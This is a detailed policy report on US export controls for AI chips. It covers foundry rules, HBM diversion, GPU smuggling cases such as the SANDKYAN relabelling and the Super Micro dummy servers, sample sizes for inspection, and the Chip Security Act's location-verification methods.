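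3. The company can rebut this presumption with evidence from a source that BIS trusts. The customer's word is not enough.

One such source is an approved chip designer. The first list had 33 names, including NVIDIA, Apple and Qualcomm. A foundry can rely on an approved designer's attestation that its chip is below the performance limits. It can also rely on an attestation from an "authorised" designer. This temporary status is for companies that have headquarters in Taiwan or certain countries friendly to the United States and no parent in China, Macau or another embargoed country. Authorised designers have to supply information about themselves, which the foundry passes on to BIS.

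The foundry can also package the die itself, outside China and the other embargoed places, and attest to the number of transistors in the finished package. The package passes if it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. If it has no HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029 (the 2025 text gives no separate figure for 2028). Any of the 24 packaging companies on a second approved list can also attest to the count.

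BIS chose transistor counts because the firms can check them without trusting the customer. The foundry multiplies the area of the die by the number of transistors its process fits into a square millimetre. At 90 million per square millimetre, roughly the density of TSMC's 7-nanometre generation, a die of 300 square millimetres counts as 27 billion transistors and passes. A package with two of these dies counts as 54 billion and fails, so the rule requires a trusted company to report on the final package. If the result is close to the limit, the foundry can use the design file to make a better estimate.

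The Supreme Court had to decide when an unfinished gun kit becomes a weapon. The foundry rule largely avoids such disputes by treating an advanced die as an AI chip until someone reliable shows it will become something else.

The rule would probably have stopped the Sophgo orders if it had been in force earlier. Sophgo is a Chinese company, so it could not have been an approved or authorised designer. For the orders to go ahead, TSMC or an approved packager would have had to finish the chips and confirm that each had fewer than 30 billion transistors. At 90 million transistors per square millimetre, that limit allows about 330 square millimetres of silicon. SemiAnalysis describes the Ascend die as large, so it would almost certainly have been over the limit.

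According to TrendForce, the Center for Strategic and International Studies warned that profit could tempt companies on the approved list to place orders on Huawei's behalf. BIS has tried to reduce this risk by vetting companies before listing them, and it can remove them later.

Foundries also have to complete a questionnaire on each authorised designer, covering whether the company is legitimate, whether it appears on a government screening list, and whether there are warning signs such as an inflated price or a freight company as the final destination. Every quarter, they report the designer's name and address and the product names and quantities sold. The reports do not have to list individual dies, but describe the consignment, as the Firearms Protocol's export papers do.

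Authorised status was due to become harder to obtain after 13 April 2026, but BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December. After that, a designer will keep the status for only 180 days after it applies for full approval. The November 2026 rule also left fewer routes for rebutting the presumption for chips from designers in countries that need a licence for AI chips. Morrison Foerster explains that the affected routes now depend on where the designer is located or its ultimate parent is headquartered, so for these companies the identity of the designer now matters more than the die's transistor count.

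### Memory exported inside low-value packages

Each Ascend also needs HBM, and China could make very little of it. SemiAnalysis estimates that Chinese buyers obtained 13 million foreign stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks each. Samsung directly supplied 11.4 million of those stacks, including 7 million in the month between the announcement of the HBM control and the date exporters had to comply.

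If those figures are right, more than half of the stockpile was exported during the month of notice, before exporters had to follow the control. Serial numbers could not have made those exports violations. A shorter notice period would have done far more to limit them. Huawei was already subject to separate restrictions, but SemiAnalysis says Samsung sold the memory to other Chinese customers, who passed it on. According to Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips*, Samsung and SK Hynix say they stopped selling to Huawei after the 2020 controls. Both accounts can be true if Huawei bought through intermediaries.

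According to Patel and colleagues, some memory still reached China after the deadline by a different route. CoAsia Electronics, Samsung's only HBM distributor in Greater China, supplied HBM2E, an older generation, to Faraday, a Taiwanese firm that designs chips for other companies. The packaging company SPIL then put the memory in a package with a cheap 16-nanometre processor. Faraday shipped the packages to China, where companies could remove the memory and reuse it.

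SemiAnalysis described these exports as "technically allowed", because the control covers HBM on its own and the processor was below the performance limits. That reading is open to doubt. In September 2025 the firm called the same products non-functional chips. If the processor did not work, it is hard to see how processing could have been the package's dominant function, and without that the exemption does not apply. (The September article also says that the control covers only memory more advanced than HBM2E, but the limit in the rule is low enough to include HBM2E.)

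The foundry rule would have been little help. It applies to 16-nanometre dies, but a cheap one has far fewer than 30 billion transistors. Faraday could probably have qualified as an authorised designer because it is Taiwanese, and SPIL's parent company, ASE, was on the list of approved packagers. BIS designed the test to find dies with too much computing power, but the valuable part here was the memory.

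The published evidence for this account is mostly financial. SemiAnalysis points out that CoAsia's revenue rose sharply in 2025, just after the control began. It says it told officials privately in late January, published its findings in April, and saw the revenue return to normal. The timing fits this account, but a distributor's revenue can rise for other reasons. The public part of the April article includes no reply from Samsung, CoAsia, Faraday or SPIL.

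SemiAnalysis also has a commercial interest in the story, because it sells market research and a discovery like this advertises its work. Its articles openly argue for tighter export controls. The account may still be true, and because it gives company names and dates, it is easier to check than most smuggling stories. A memory stack found in an Ascend chip and traced to one of Faraday's packages would be much stronger evidence.

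It is also unclear how much memory took this route. Patel and colleagues count 1.6 million stacks from sources other than Samsung's direct sales, which is a rough upper limit for this route if the total includes the packaged memory. That would be enough for 200,000 910Cs. By September 2025 they believed the route had closed, though they thought other smuggling might be continuing.

Even a few hundred thousand stacks would matter to Huawei because it has more dies than it has memory for. In the same article, SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT, China's main memory maker, would produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. With unlimited memory, Huawei could have built more than 5 million. In 2026 Epoch AI, a research group, still called HBM the key bottleneck in Huawei's production and expected Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as NVIDIA that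 year.

### What a number on each part would have added

In the Sophgo case, investigators would have learned little about the buyer from a serial number. TSMC makes each design for one customer, using a set of patterned plates reserved for that design. Once a teardown laboratory has matched a die to a design, TSMC can look up who ordered it. Investigators tracing an ordinary chip need to know which of many buyers received it, but every die of this design had gone to Sophgo, so a register of 2.9 million serial numbers would have listed the same customer for each one. TSMC lacked the name of the company that Sophgo was buying for.

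A manufacturing date on each die would be more useful. In April 2025 SemiAnalysis repeated a rumour that Huawei was still getting wafers from TSMC through another company, but said it could not verify this. By September it believed that Huawei was using shell companies to have TSMC make networking chips. A teardown of a new Ascend shows that TSMC made the die, but the die could have come from the old stockpile. If an electronic ID gave the wafer's lot, TSMC could look up when it made the wafer. Any die made after the Sophgo orders stopped would point to a new leak. Date codes on foreign parts in Russian drones provide the same kind of evidence.

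The case for individual numbers is stronger for memory, because Samsung sells the same kind of stack to many customers and the design does not identify the buyer. TechInsights found HBM2E in the 910C, but it could have come from stock that Samsung exported before the deadline or from the packages SemiAnalysis described. If these stacks follow the JEDEC standard described earlier, each one stores its week of manufacture and a serial number.

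If a Samsung stack found in an Ascend was made in March 2025, its week of manufacture alone would prove that the control had failed somewhere, because the stack could not have left before the control took effect. An older stack would have to be traced through Samsung's record of its sale to CoAsia, CoAsia's record of its transfer to Faraday, and SPIL's record of the package it went into. If that package was supposed to be in a Chinese customer's product but its memory was in an Ascend, someone must have taken the package apart.

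A record of packages alone would not reveal this, because the package's number would probably be discarded with the unwanted processor. The stack survives, so it needs its own entry, linked to the package it went into.

Investigators would not need to examine many accelerators, because each 910C contains eight stacks with numbers to trace. If one stack in ten had come through the packaged route and Huawei's factory had mixed its stock thoroughly, a given 910C would have a 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%, chance of containing at least one such stack. Five accelerators would almost certainly be enough to find one. In practice, stacks from the same delivery probably end up in the same accelerators, so investigators would have to open more of them. Each teardown also needs a laboratory and someone able to obtain an Ascend.

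All of this happens after the parts have shipped. To stop the shipments, someone would have had to ask different questions at the time of sale. TSMC could have asked Sophgo which product needed so many large dies and who would buy it. In the memory case, if SemiAnalysis is right, the companies knew who the next buyer was, and the warning sign was the product itself. HBM is expensive, and few designers would pay to put it beside a processor too weak to use it. Before exempting packaged memory, BIS could require exporters to explain such a combination or show that the finished product works.

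Finding out who controls a customer is also not enough if the law treats the customer as a separate company. In September 2025 BIS published a rule extending the restrictions on certain listed companies to their affiliates, but suspended it that November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the rule on hold until 10 January 2027. Until then, a supplier that discovers its customer belongs to a listed company does not automatically have to apply that company's restrictions to the customer, though other controls may still block the sale.

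## Rebuilt graphics cards and relabelled servers in smuggling cases

NVIDIA products also reach China after leaving the factory complete and fully marked, and smugglers deal with the marks in different ways. Chinese workshops remove the chips from gaming cards and discard the boards. US prosecutors say that one ring put an invented brand's labels over the original ones on GPU baseboards, and that three people linked to the server maker Super Micro passed off fake servers as real ones.

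### Gaming cards on new boards

The GeForce RTX 4090 is a graphics card for video games, but its processor is also fast enough for AI. It performs about 330 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a processing score of about 5,300, above the export limit of 4,800. The United States restricted its sale to China in late 2023. The newer, faster RTX 5090 also exceeds the limit.

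Gaming cards fit badly into servers because their coolers are thick and blow hot air into the case. So workshops heat the board until the solder melts, lift off the processor and memory chips, and solder them to a new board with a slimmer cooler that pushes the air out the back. Some workshops also double the memory of a 4090 from 24 to 48 GB.

Press reports in late 2023 estimated that workshops had rebuilt thousands of 4090s. The estimate is rough because it was based mostly on photographs from workshops and on leftover parts offered for sale. Workshops later rebuilt 5090s as well.

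The card maker's sticker and any serial number stored on the board stay with the old board. The processor keeps its electronic chip ID and very probably its UUID. The memory is harder to identify because gaming cards use a simpler type than HBM, and this simpler type normally reports its manufacturer but no serial number.

The old boards can also mislead investigators. Repairers in the United States have opened faulty 4090s and found the processor and memory missing. Such a card still has its original sticker, so a register based on stickers would list the card as being in an American home while its processor was running in a Chinese server.

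The chip ID would help only if someone had recorded who bought the card. NVIDIA would have to know which card maker received the chip, and the card maker would have to know which card it went into. The trace would then lead to a shop, which, unlike an American gun dealer, has no duty to record its customers' names.

Repair shops do similar work on restricted accelerators. In July 2025 Reuters described about a dozen small companies in Shenzhen that repaired NVIDIA's A100s and H100s. One handled up to 500 a month and had a test room for 256 servers. Some of the A100s may have arrived legally before the controls began in 2022, but the H100 went on sale at about the time they began, so most of the H100s had probably been smuggled. A shop that moves a smuggled GPU to a new board is unlikely to report the change.

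### SANDKYAN labels on NVIDIA baseboards

In December 2025 US officials announced a case in which smugglers changed the labels on GPUs but left the boards alone. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 GPUs. The Wire China reports that Hsu agreed to buy more than 7,000 of them from Lenovo. Hsu was due to be sentenced in February 2026.

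Prosecutors also charged Fanyue Gong, who owned a technology company in New York, and Benlin Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Chinese IT company. The charges against both are allegations.

According to the criminal complaint against Gong, he hired people known as "engineers" through a group chat whose name translates as "stick labels in warehouses". They drove to warehouses in New Jersey, where preprinted labels were waiting, and covered NVIDIA's name and barcodes with labels for SANDKYAN, a brand that apparently did not exist. A photograph in the chat showed a baseboard with eight of these labels, presumably one for each GPU. On 29 April 2025 the group reported finishing 60 units, which investigators took to be baseboards. If each held eight GPUs, the workers had disguised 480 in a day.

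The boxes also got new labels, with invented model numbers, serial numbers and QR codes, that described the contents as an "Adapter Group" made in Taiwan. A New York shipping company had been filing export declarations for similar "adapters", to be sent without a licence to an air freight facility near Toronto. An officer who scanned a new label would have found a serial number that matched the paperwork. Even a complete register of NVIDIA serial numbers would not have exposed the shipment unless the officer recognised the hardware and wondered why its number was missing.

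Investigators learned of the goods from information about pallets in a New Jersey warehouse. According to *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), a Commerce Department agent's affidavit in Yuan's case, an undercover agent went there on 12 May and saw two men changing the labels. After officials removed the goods, the smugglers thought the undercover agent had stolen them and offered $1 million for their return, but insisted on an inspection first. Yuan allegedly helped organise six inspectors, who opened every box and checked the contents against a packing list.

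The agents then took formal custody of goods worth about $30.3 million:

- 91 baseboards with H200 GPUs
- 20 baseboards with A100 GPUs
- 31 Super Micro servers
- 14 boxes of ten H200 units
- 23 baseboards that agents could not identify "due to label modifications"

The 23 unidentified baseboards were probably A100s. The smugglers' packing list includes 43 A100 modules, which equals the 20 known A100 baseboards plus the 23 unidentified ones. It also includes 91 H200 baseboards, 14 cards, and 2 whole servers and 29 motherboards, which together make 31. The identification is an inference from the totals, but Fox's affidavit gives both sets of figures.

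New stickers do not change the serial numbers stored inside a baseboard, but reading those numbers requires a working server. The agents in the warehouse had to rely on paperwork they found there. An invoice on one pallet named an Australian company as the buyer of 100 H200s, and two shipping documents in discarded packaging named a retailer in Massachusetts. The stored serial numbers could have provided a lead for every board if the sellers had recorded them.

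For another batch of GPUs, someone told an employee of Yuan's company to replace NVIDIA's labels with fake ones. According to Fox, Yuan worried that fake labels would look suspicious, and the employee removed the originals without replacing them. A missing label is a stronger warning than a false one if the law requires every module to carry a label, but without that requirement an exporter can say the label fell off.

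### Dummy servers in a warehouse

In the Super Micro case, the smugglers allegedly had to make it look as if missing servers were still there. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarises an indictment, unsealed on 19 March 2026, that charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of the company; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker.

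Prosecutors allege that the three directed a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled them in the United States and shipped them through Taiwan. After delivery, a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors have not said that all of those servers were diverted, but they allege that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

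Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious and began an audit in late 2024, according to Fortune (2026). They also put shipments on hold, but Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to have the holds lifted. According to the indictment, as described in *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-center space for all the servers it was buying.

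The defendants and their associates allegedly showed auditors thousands of non-working replicas of the servers. Super Micro's staff counted 2,107 servers at an audit in August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. Prosecutors say the real servers had already gone to China.

The Commerce Department planned its own inspection that December. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing some of the same replicas. They used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the dummies and their boxes. Singh, Freifeld and Nellis reported for Reuters that the stickers came from the real machines, but the Department of Justice's summary does not give their source. The summary also describes the sticker-swapping only for this inspection, so the thousands of dummies may not all have had genuine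 serial numbers.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026, according to Freifeld's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The four counts covered conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* gives the sentencing date as 8 September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in 2027, and Chang remains at large, so no court has yet tested most of the evidence at trial.

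Super Micro is not a defendant. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, said the alleged conduct broke company policy and the individuals had deceived the company. If the charges are true, a board member helped to defeat his own company's checks. FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026), a policy brief from a Washington think tank, states the lesson in its title. A regulator that relied only on the manufacturer's inspection reports would have received false information.

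### What a check at each layer would have found

In all three kinds of case, the sticker failed but the numbers inside the hardware survived. Those numbers could have exposed the deception only if someone had read them in the right place.

| Method | Marks lost or made misleading | Marks that remained | Check that would have exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt gaming card | Board, sticker and any stored serial number | The processor's chip ID and probably its UUID | Reading the rebuilt card and comparing it with sales records |
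| SANDKYAN baseboard | Labels on the boards and boxes | Stored serial numbers, UUIDs and chip IDs | Installing a board in a server at the port or after seizure |
| Dummy server | Stickers on replicas and their boxes | All the electronic numbers, but inside servers that had gone to China | Switching on a supposed server in the warehouse |

Checking the gaming cards also requires finding them after they have been rebuilt and installed in Chinese servers. The SANDKYAN baseboards were easier to catch because they passed through American warehouses with their electronics intact.

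Numbers on individual GPUs would have helped little in first discovering the dummy servers, because a server that cannot start is suspicious whatever its number. GPU numbers matter if smugglers substitute a working but cheaper server. They could fit old GPUs into a genuine chassis with the right sticker, or remove six of its eight GPUs. An inspector who read the GPUs' UUIDs and compared them with the seller's list would notice either change.

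An inspector would need to take the list of UUIDs from NVIDIA's and the server maker's own records. If Company-1, the company under inspection, supplied the list, it could write down whatever was in the warehouse.

Serial numbers for memory stacks would have been unnecessary here, because all the stacks left with their GPUs. They are more useful when someone recovers memory from a package, as SemiAnalysis alleged in the Faraday case.

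### How many servers to switch on

Switching on 2,107 servers would take weeks, but a small random sample is often enough. The arithmetic is the same as for finding a diverted memory stack in an Ascend. If a fraction *f* of the servers are dummies and an inspector chooses *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one dummy is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If 10% of the units are dummies, ten random checks have about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of finding at least one, and 29 checks have about a 95% chance.

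| Share of dummies | Checks needed for at least a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |

The formula treats each choice as independent, as if the inspector might pick the same server twice. An inspector who never repeats a server has a slightly better chance of finding a dummy. In a warehouse of 2,107 servers, including 211 dummies, 29 checks have a 95.4% chance of finding at least one.

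If every server in the August audit was a dummy, an inspector could have found out by switching on any one of them. If smugglers had replaced only a fifth of the servers, roughly the share of Company-1's purchases by value that prosecutors say went to China in those few weeks, an inspector would have needed to check 14. Reading all 2,107 stickers would not have shown whether any of the servers were real.

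The number of checks needed depends on the share of dummies and hardly at all on the size of the warehouse, so the same 29 checks work about as well for 20,000 servers as for 2,000. If each check took 20 minutes, one technician could finish all 29 in about ten hours. Large buyers therefore have no good reason to object that inspections would take too long.

The calculation fails if the buyer can influence which servers the inspector chooses. A company with 100 real servers and 2,000 dummies could put the real ones by the door, and a friendly auditor could test 29 of those without finding anything wrong. The inspector needs a complete list of serial numbers, a random selection made on the spot, and permission to open any box.

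Inspectors can't run boxed servers under load without a suitable power supply and cooling. They could bring a test bench, but opening the case would be enough if the replicas had no convincing parts inside. A genuine server may also fail to start because it is broken, so one failure calls for a closer look but does not prove diversion.

Even a perfect inspection shows only what is at a site that day. A company could pass and ship its servers to China the next week. Remote location checks could help with this, since a government could repeat them without sending anyone to the site. A company could also move the same real servers between warehouses before each visit, which inspecting several warehouses on the same day would prevent.

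### How much hardware smugglers move, and in what form

The amounts in court cases give a minimum for what prosecutors believe they can prove, but they are hard to add up. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) gives a total of about $974 million for four American cases. That total combines the value of hardware in three cases with wire payments in the fourth. It also includes goods that agents stopped before export, and much of it rests on charges that no court has yet decided.

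| Case | What the smugglers allegedly moved or tried to move | Reported amount |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | Whole servers | At least $510 million diverted |
| Earthmade Computer, Los Angeles | Whole servers | More than $300 million |
| Hao Global, Houston | H100 and H200 GPUs | At least $160 million |
| Janford Realtor, Tampa | 450 GPUs and 10 supercomputers | $3.89 million in payments |

In the newest of the four cases, prosecutors accuse Earthmade's owner, Greg Lui, of sending servers to China through third countries with false paperwork (Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer*, 2026). In the Tampa case, Fortune (2025) reports that the ring allegedly shipped 400 A100s. Law enforcement disrupted two later shipments, one of 50 H200s and one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s.

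Whole servers account for about 83% of Dennis's total by value, but the count of cases is more even. Two of the four involved only servers, and the Tampa ring dealt in both separate GPUs and complete servers. The Houston case is harder to classify because the goods in the New Jersey warehouse, which investigators linked to the same network, included 134 baseboards as well as 31 servers. A baseboard falls between the two categories, since it holds several GPUs but still needs a server around it. A law that required records only for complete servers would not have covered most of those goods.

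In another case, the Department of Justice accuses two people of exporting GPUs to China through ALX Solutions, a California company, between 2022 and 2025. According to EconoTimes, prosecutors in Taiwan indicted nine people in August 2026 and allege that 74 of 130 servers with B300 GPUs entered China.

Converting dollars into chips adds more uncertainty. Hsu's figures work out at roughly $23,000 per GPU, if the $160 million covers about the same 7,000 GPUs that The Wire China describes. At that price, the $510 million in the Super Micro case would equal about 22,000 GPUs, which is probably too high because the money also paid for the rest of each server and some of the GPUs were more expensive B200s. An FBI official referred to "hundreds of servers", which would mean fewer than 8,000 GPUs at eight per server. Estimates for this well-documented diversion can therefore differ by a factor of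 almost three.

Trade records give a much smaller total. *Covert Compute*, a report for the research group C4ADS (Kondi 2026), identified 50 shipments of restricted NVIDIA GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, or $268,000 each on average. Kondi also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, as part of larger contracts.

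Kondi says these findings almost certainly understate the real volume, because they include only chips that the documents explicitly mention. The SANDKYAN shipments show how large this gap could be, since the exporter declared adapters and anyone searching customs data for NVIDIA GPUs would have missed them. The buyers in Kondi's university records, by contrast, had little reason to hide their purchases from their own government.

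The same report examines Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion of NVIDIA hardware between 2022 and 2025. Kondi found that its ultimate owners may have ties to China. That could justify an investigation, but it does not show that the hardware went to China, so the $4.6 billion does not belong in an estimate of smuggled goods.

In 2025, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had probably taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in total in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. At Hsu's price, 140,000 chips would cost about $3.2 billion, more than three times Dennis's total for all four cases. The range is wide because researchers have to combine court records, advertisements and interviews with guesses about how much smuggling goes undetected.

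The split between servers and separate GPUs is just as uncertain. Separate GPUs probably make up a larger share of actual smuggling than of court cases, because a few GPUs can travel in an ordinary parcel, while a diversion worth hundreds of millions of dollars attracts attention from banks, compliance staff and the FBI.

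## The Chip Security Act: tracking a chip that can identify itself

Estimates of chip smuggling vary so widely partly because nobody has to keep track of an accelerator after it leaves the United States. The Chip Security Act, which Congress may soon pass as part of its annual defence bill, would require a reliable way to check whether anyone has diverted an exported AI chip. A gun part can only carry a number for somebody to read, but a modern accelerator also holds a secret key, which it can use to prove its identity over the internet. One of the methods in the bill relies on that key.

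### What the bill covers

Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, introduced the bill in May 2025. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a new draft he offered in June 2026, defines a "covered integrated circuit product" mainly by export code. The definition includes anything under 3A090 (AI chips and loose HBM) or 4A090 (computers that contain AI chips). It also includes the ".z" codes, which cover products listed for another reason, such as encryption, that also exceed the AI limits. The Commerce Department would then have to limit the definition to items designed or marketed for data centers. The draft excludes central processors and network switches.

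| Item | Does the June draft cover it? |
|---|---|
| GPU package or module | Yes, as an AI chip or an assembly that contains one |
| Baseboard or server | Yes, if it contains a controlled AI chip |
| Bare computing die | Probably, but a company that only manufactures it has no duty |
| Loose HBM stack | On paper, because loose HBM has a 3A090 code |
| Gaming card such as the RTX 4090 | No, because it is not a data-center product |

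It is unclear how the draft would apply to memory. It refers to all of 3A090 without excluding HBM, but its methods suit a finished processor at a customer's site. A loose HBM stack normally goes to a packaging plant, which soon builds it into another product. Commerce could ask the plant to account for its stacks, or it could drop memory from the definition.

The draft does not direct Commerce to impose the duty on a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. In the Sophgo case, the duty would therefore have fallen on Sophgo, not TSMC. Samsung designs the memory it makes, so this clause would not exempt it.

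The draft also does not direct Commerce to apply any requirement to chips inside the United States. The smugglers who relabelled GPUs in New Jersey had bought them from American sellers and declared them as adapters. If NVIDIA had set up location checks only on the chips it exported, those GPUs would have had none.

The definition also covers more than one unit. In the shipment of 1,000 servers described earlier, each server, each baseboard and each of the 8,000 GPUs is a covered product. The unit officials count would depend on the method. An inspector might count only the 1,000 chassis, but a remote check would need 8,000 replies, because each GPU has its own key.

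### The permitted methods

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blogger's commentary, quotes the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026. That version requires each exported chip to have a "chip security mechanism", a broad term that includes inspections as well as software. The Commerce Department decides which mechanisms are acceptable, and under the June draft it could set different ones for different regions and buyers.

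One option is a periodic audit or inventory at the buyer's approved site. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, points out that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so a buyer might have time to move incriminating hardware before the auditors arrive. Commerce could fix this in its regulations.

Another is a periodic statement by a company headquartered in the United States, or another company that Commerce considers reliable, that it can account for all its chips. An American company has to show that it keeps continuous, secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. This would suit a cloud company that runs its own data centers abroad. Super Micro could not have made such a statement about servers it had sold, because it gave up control on delivery.

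The bill also permits ping-based location verification, which times a chip's signed replies to trusted servers to calculate how far from them it could be. Commerce can accept any other method that shows "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

### Deadlines, reports and records

Rehman compares the deadlines in the March version with those in the original bill. The June draft keeps most of the later deadlines. Most deadlines run from the date the bill becomes law, but the two-year period for requiring stronger mechanisms begins only when Commerce finishes assessing them.

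| Step | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require a mechanism on exported chips | 180 days | 1 year | 1 year |
| Set up reports of possible diversion | 180 days | 1 year | 1 year, if Commerce wants them |
| Assess stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | 2 years |
| Require stronger mechanisms | A duty | An option, within 2 more years | An option, within 2 more years |

If the bill became law in December 2026, exporters might not need a mechanism until December 2027, or a stronger one until about the end of 2030. Rehman assumes industry pressure lengthened the deadlines. Commerce can act sooner, but the June draft adds work it must finish first, including a report to Congress within 210 days and proposed regulations within 270. The draft also lets Commerce waive the requirements if they put too great a burden on American competitiveness and the draft's other conditions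 are met.

The change to the reporting duty may matter more than the dates. Under the March version, companies would have to tell BIS if, after a reasonable time for repairs, a mechanism still failed to confirm that a chip was outside forbidden destinations. They would also have to report evidence of tampering. In the June draft, the regulations "may include" this duty. If Commerce left it out, a company could notice that 500 chips had stopped replying and not tell BIS.

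Both versions allow Commerce to keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad, but neither requires it. The June draft lets officials demand the information for this record from anyone who designs, makes, sells or distributes the chips. That includes the resellers where many traces of ordinary chips have ended, and the power would give the United States the beginnings of a chip registry.

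The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the March version would create extra work for ten full-time employees at BIS, costing $12 million through 2031, excluding what companies would spend on the mechanisms. The office expects companies to have the information for the record "readily available", which seems optimistic given how little Texas Instruments knew about its online customers. NVIDIA sells far fewer and far more expensive products, but it also relies on distributors and server makers.

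### Progress through Congress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), chairman Brian Mast said the country needed confidence that exported chips would not reach the Chinese military. The bill history on wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act* gives the vote as 42 to 0, but Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote.

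In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) described plans to add the Chip Security Act to the Senate's defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act. The Chinese embassy in Washington objected to "inserting negative content about China" into the legislation.

On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, supported the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his approval was the last needed to attach all three bills to the defence bill, and that congressional leaders expected to release the text within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Chip Security Act will probably become law. Its final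 wording could follow the March version, the June draft or neither.

### How a ping limits where a chip can be

Satellite positioning signals often cannot get through the walls of a data center, and a smuggler can fake them, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. A ping instead uses the chip's ordinary network connection. It relies on remote attestation, a security feature that lets hardware prove its identity to a distant computer. Advanced chips already have this feature, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*.

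A check would work roughly as follows.

1. Before the sale, the maker puts a secret key in the chip and keeps a matching public key, which can verify the chip's signatures but cannot create them.
2. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number, called a challenge, and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends the result back.
4. The server stops the clock and checks the signature. A valid one shows that the reply came from a device holding that key. Because the number was random, nobody could have recorded the reply in advance.
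5. The server converts the delay into the greatest distance the signal could have covered.

Suppose a buyer declares that a GPU is in Johor, Malaysia, about 30 kilometres from a landmark in Singapore. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, and the signal has to go out and back, so

maximum distance = delay × 200 ÷ 2.

If the signed reply arrives after 6 milliseconds, the GPU is at most 600 kilometres from Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds. The GPU is therefore not in Hainan or anywhere else in mainland China, though it could be in another part of Malaysia or in Indonesia.

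The limit of 600 kilometres is 20 times the true distance. A 60-kilometre round trip takes only 0.3 milliseconds in fibre. The other 5.7 milliseconds come from indirect cable routes, busy network equipment and the time the chip takes to sign the number. The server cannot distinguish these delays from travel time, so it has to count them as distance. It can send many pings and use the fastest reply, which removes most of the effect of temporary congestion but not the signing time.

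A regulator would take a risk by subtracting a typical signing time. If it subtracted 4 milliseconds and a smuggler found a way to sign in 1 millisecond, the chip would seem up to 300 kilometres closer than it was.

Signals also travel faster through air than through glass, at almost 300 kilometres per millisecond. A cautious regulator would allow for the possibility that a smuggler uses a radio or laser link, which makes the limit even looser.

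| Delay | Greatest distance by fibre | Greatest distance at the speed of light | Does it rule out Hainan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 ms | 600 km | 900 km | Yes |
| 15 ms | 1,500 km | 2,250 km | Only if the signal went by fibre |
| 25 ms | 2,500 km | 3,750 km | No |

Extra delay can only make a chip look farther away. A smuggler could leave an ordinary computer in Johor to receive the challenge and pass it to a GPU in Hainan, but the signal would still have to travel the whole distance. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* quotes the researcher Erich Grunewald as saying that officials "can rule out that the chip is further away" than the delay allows.

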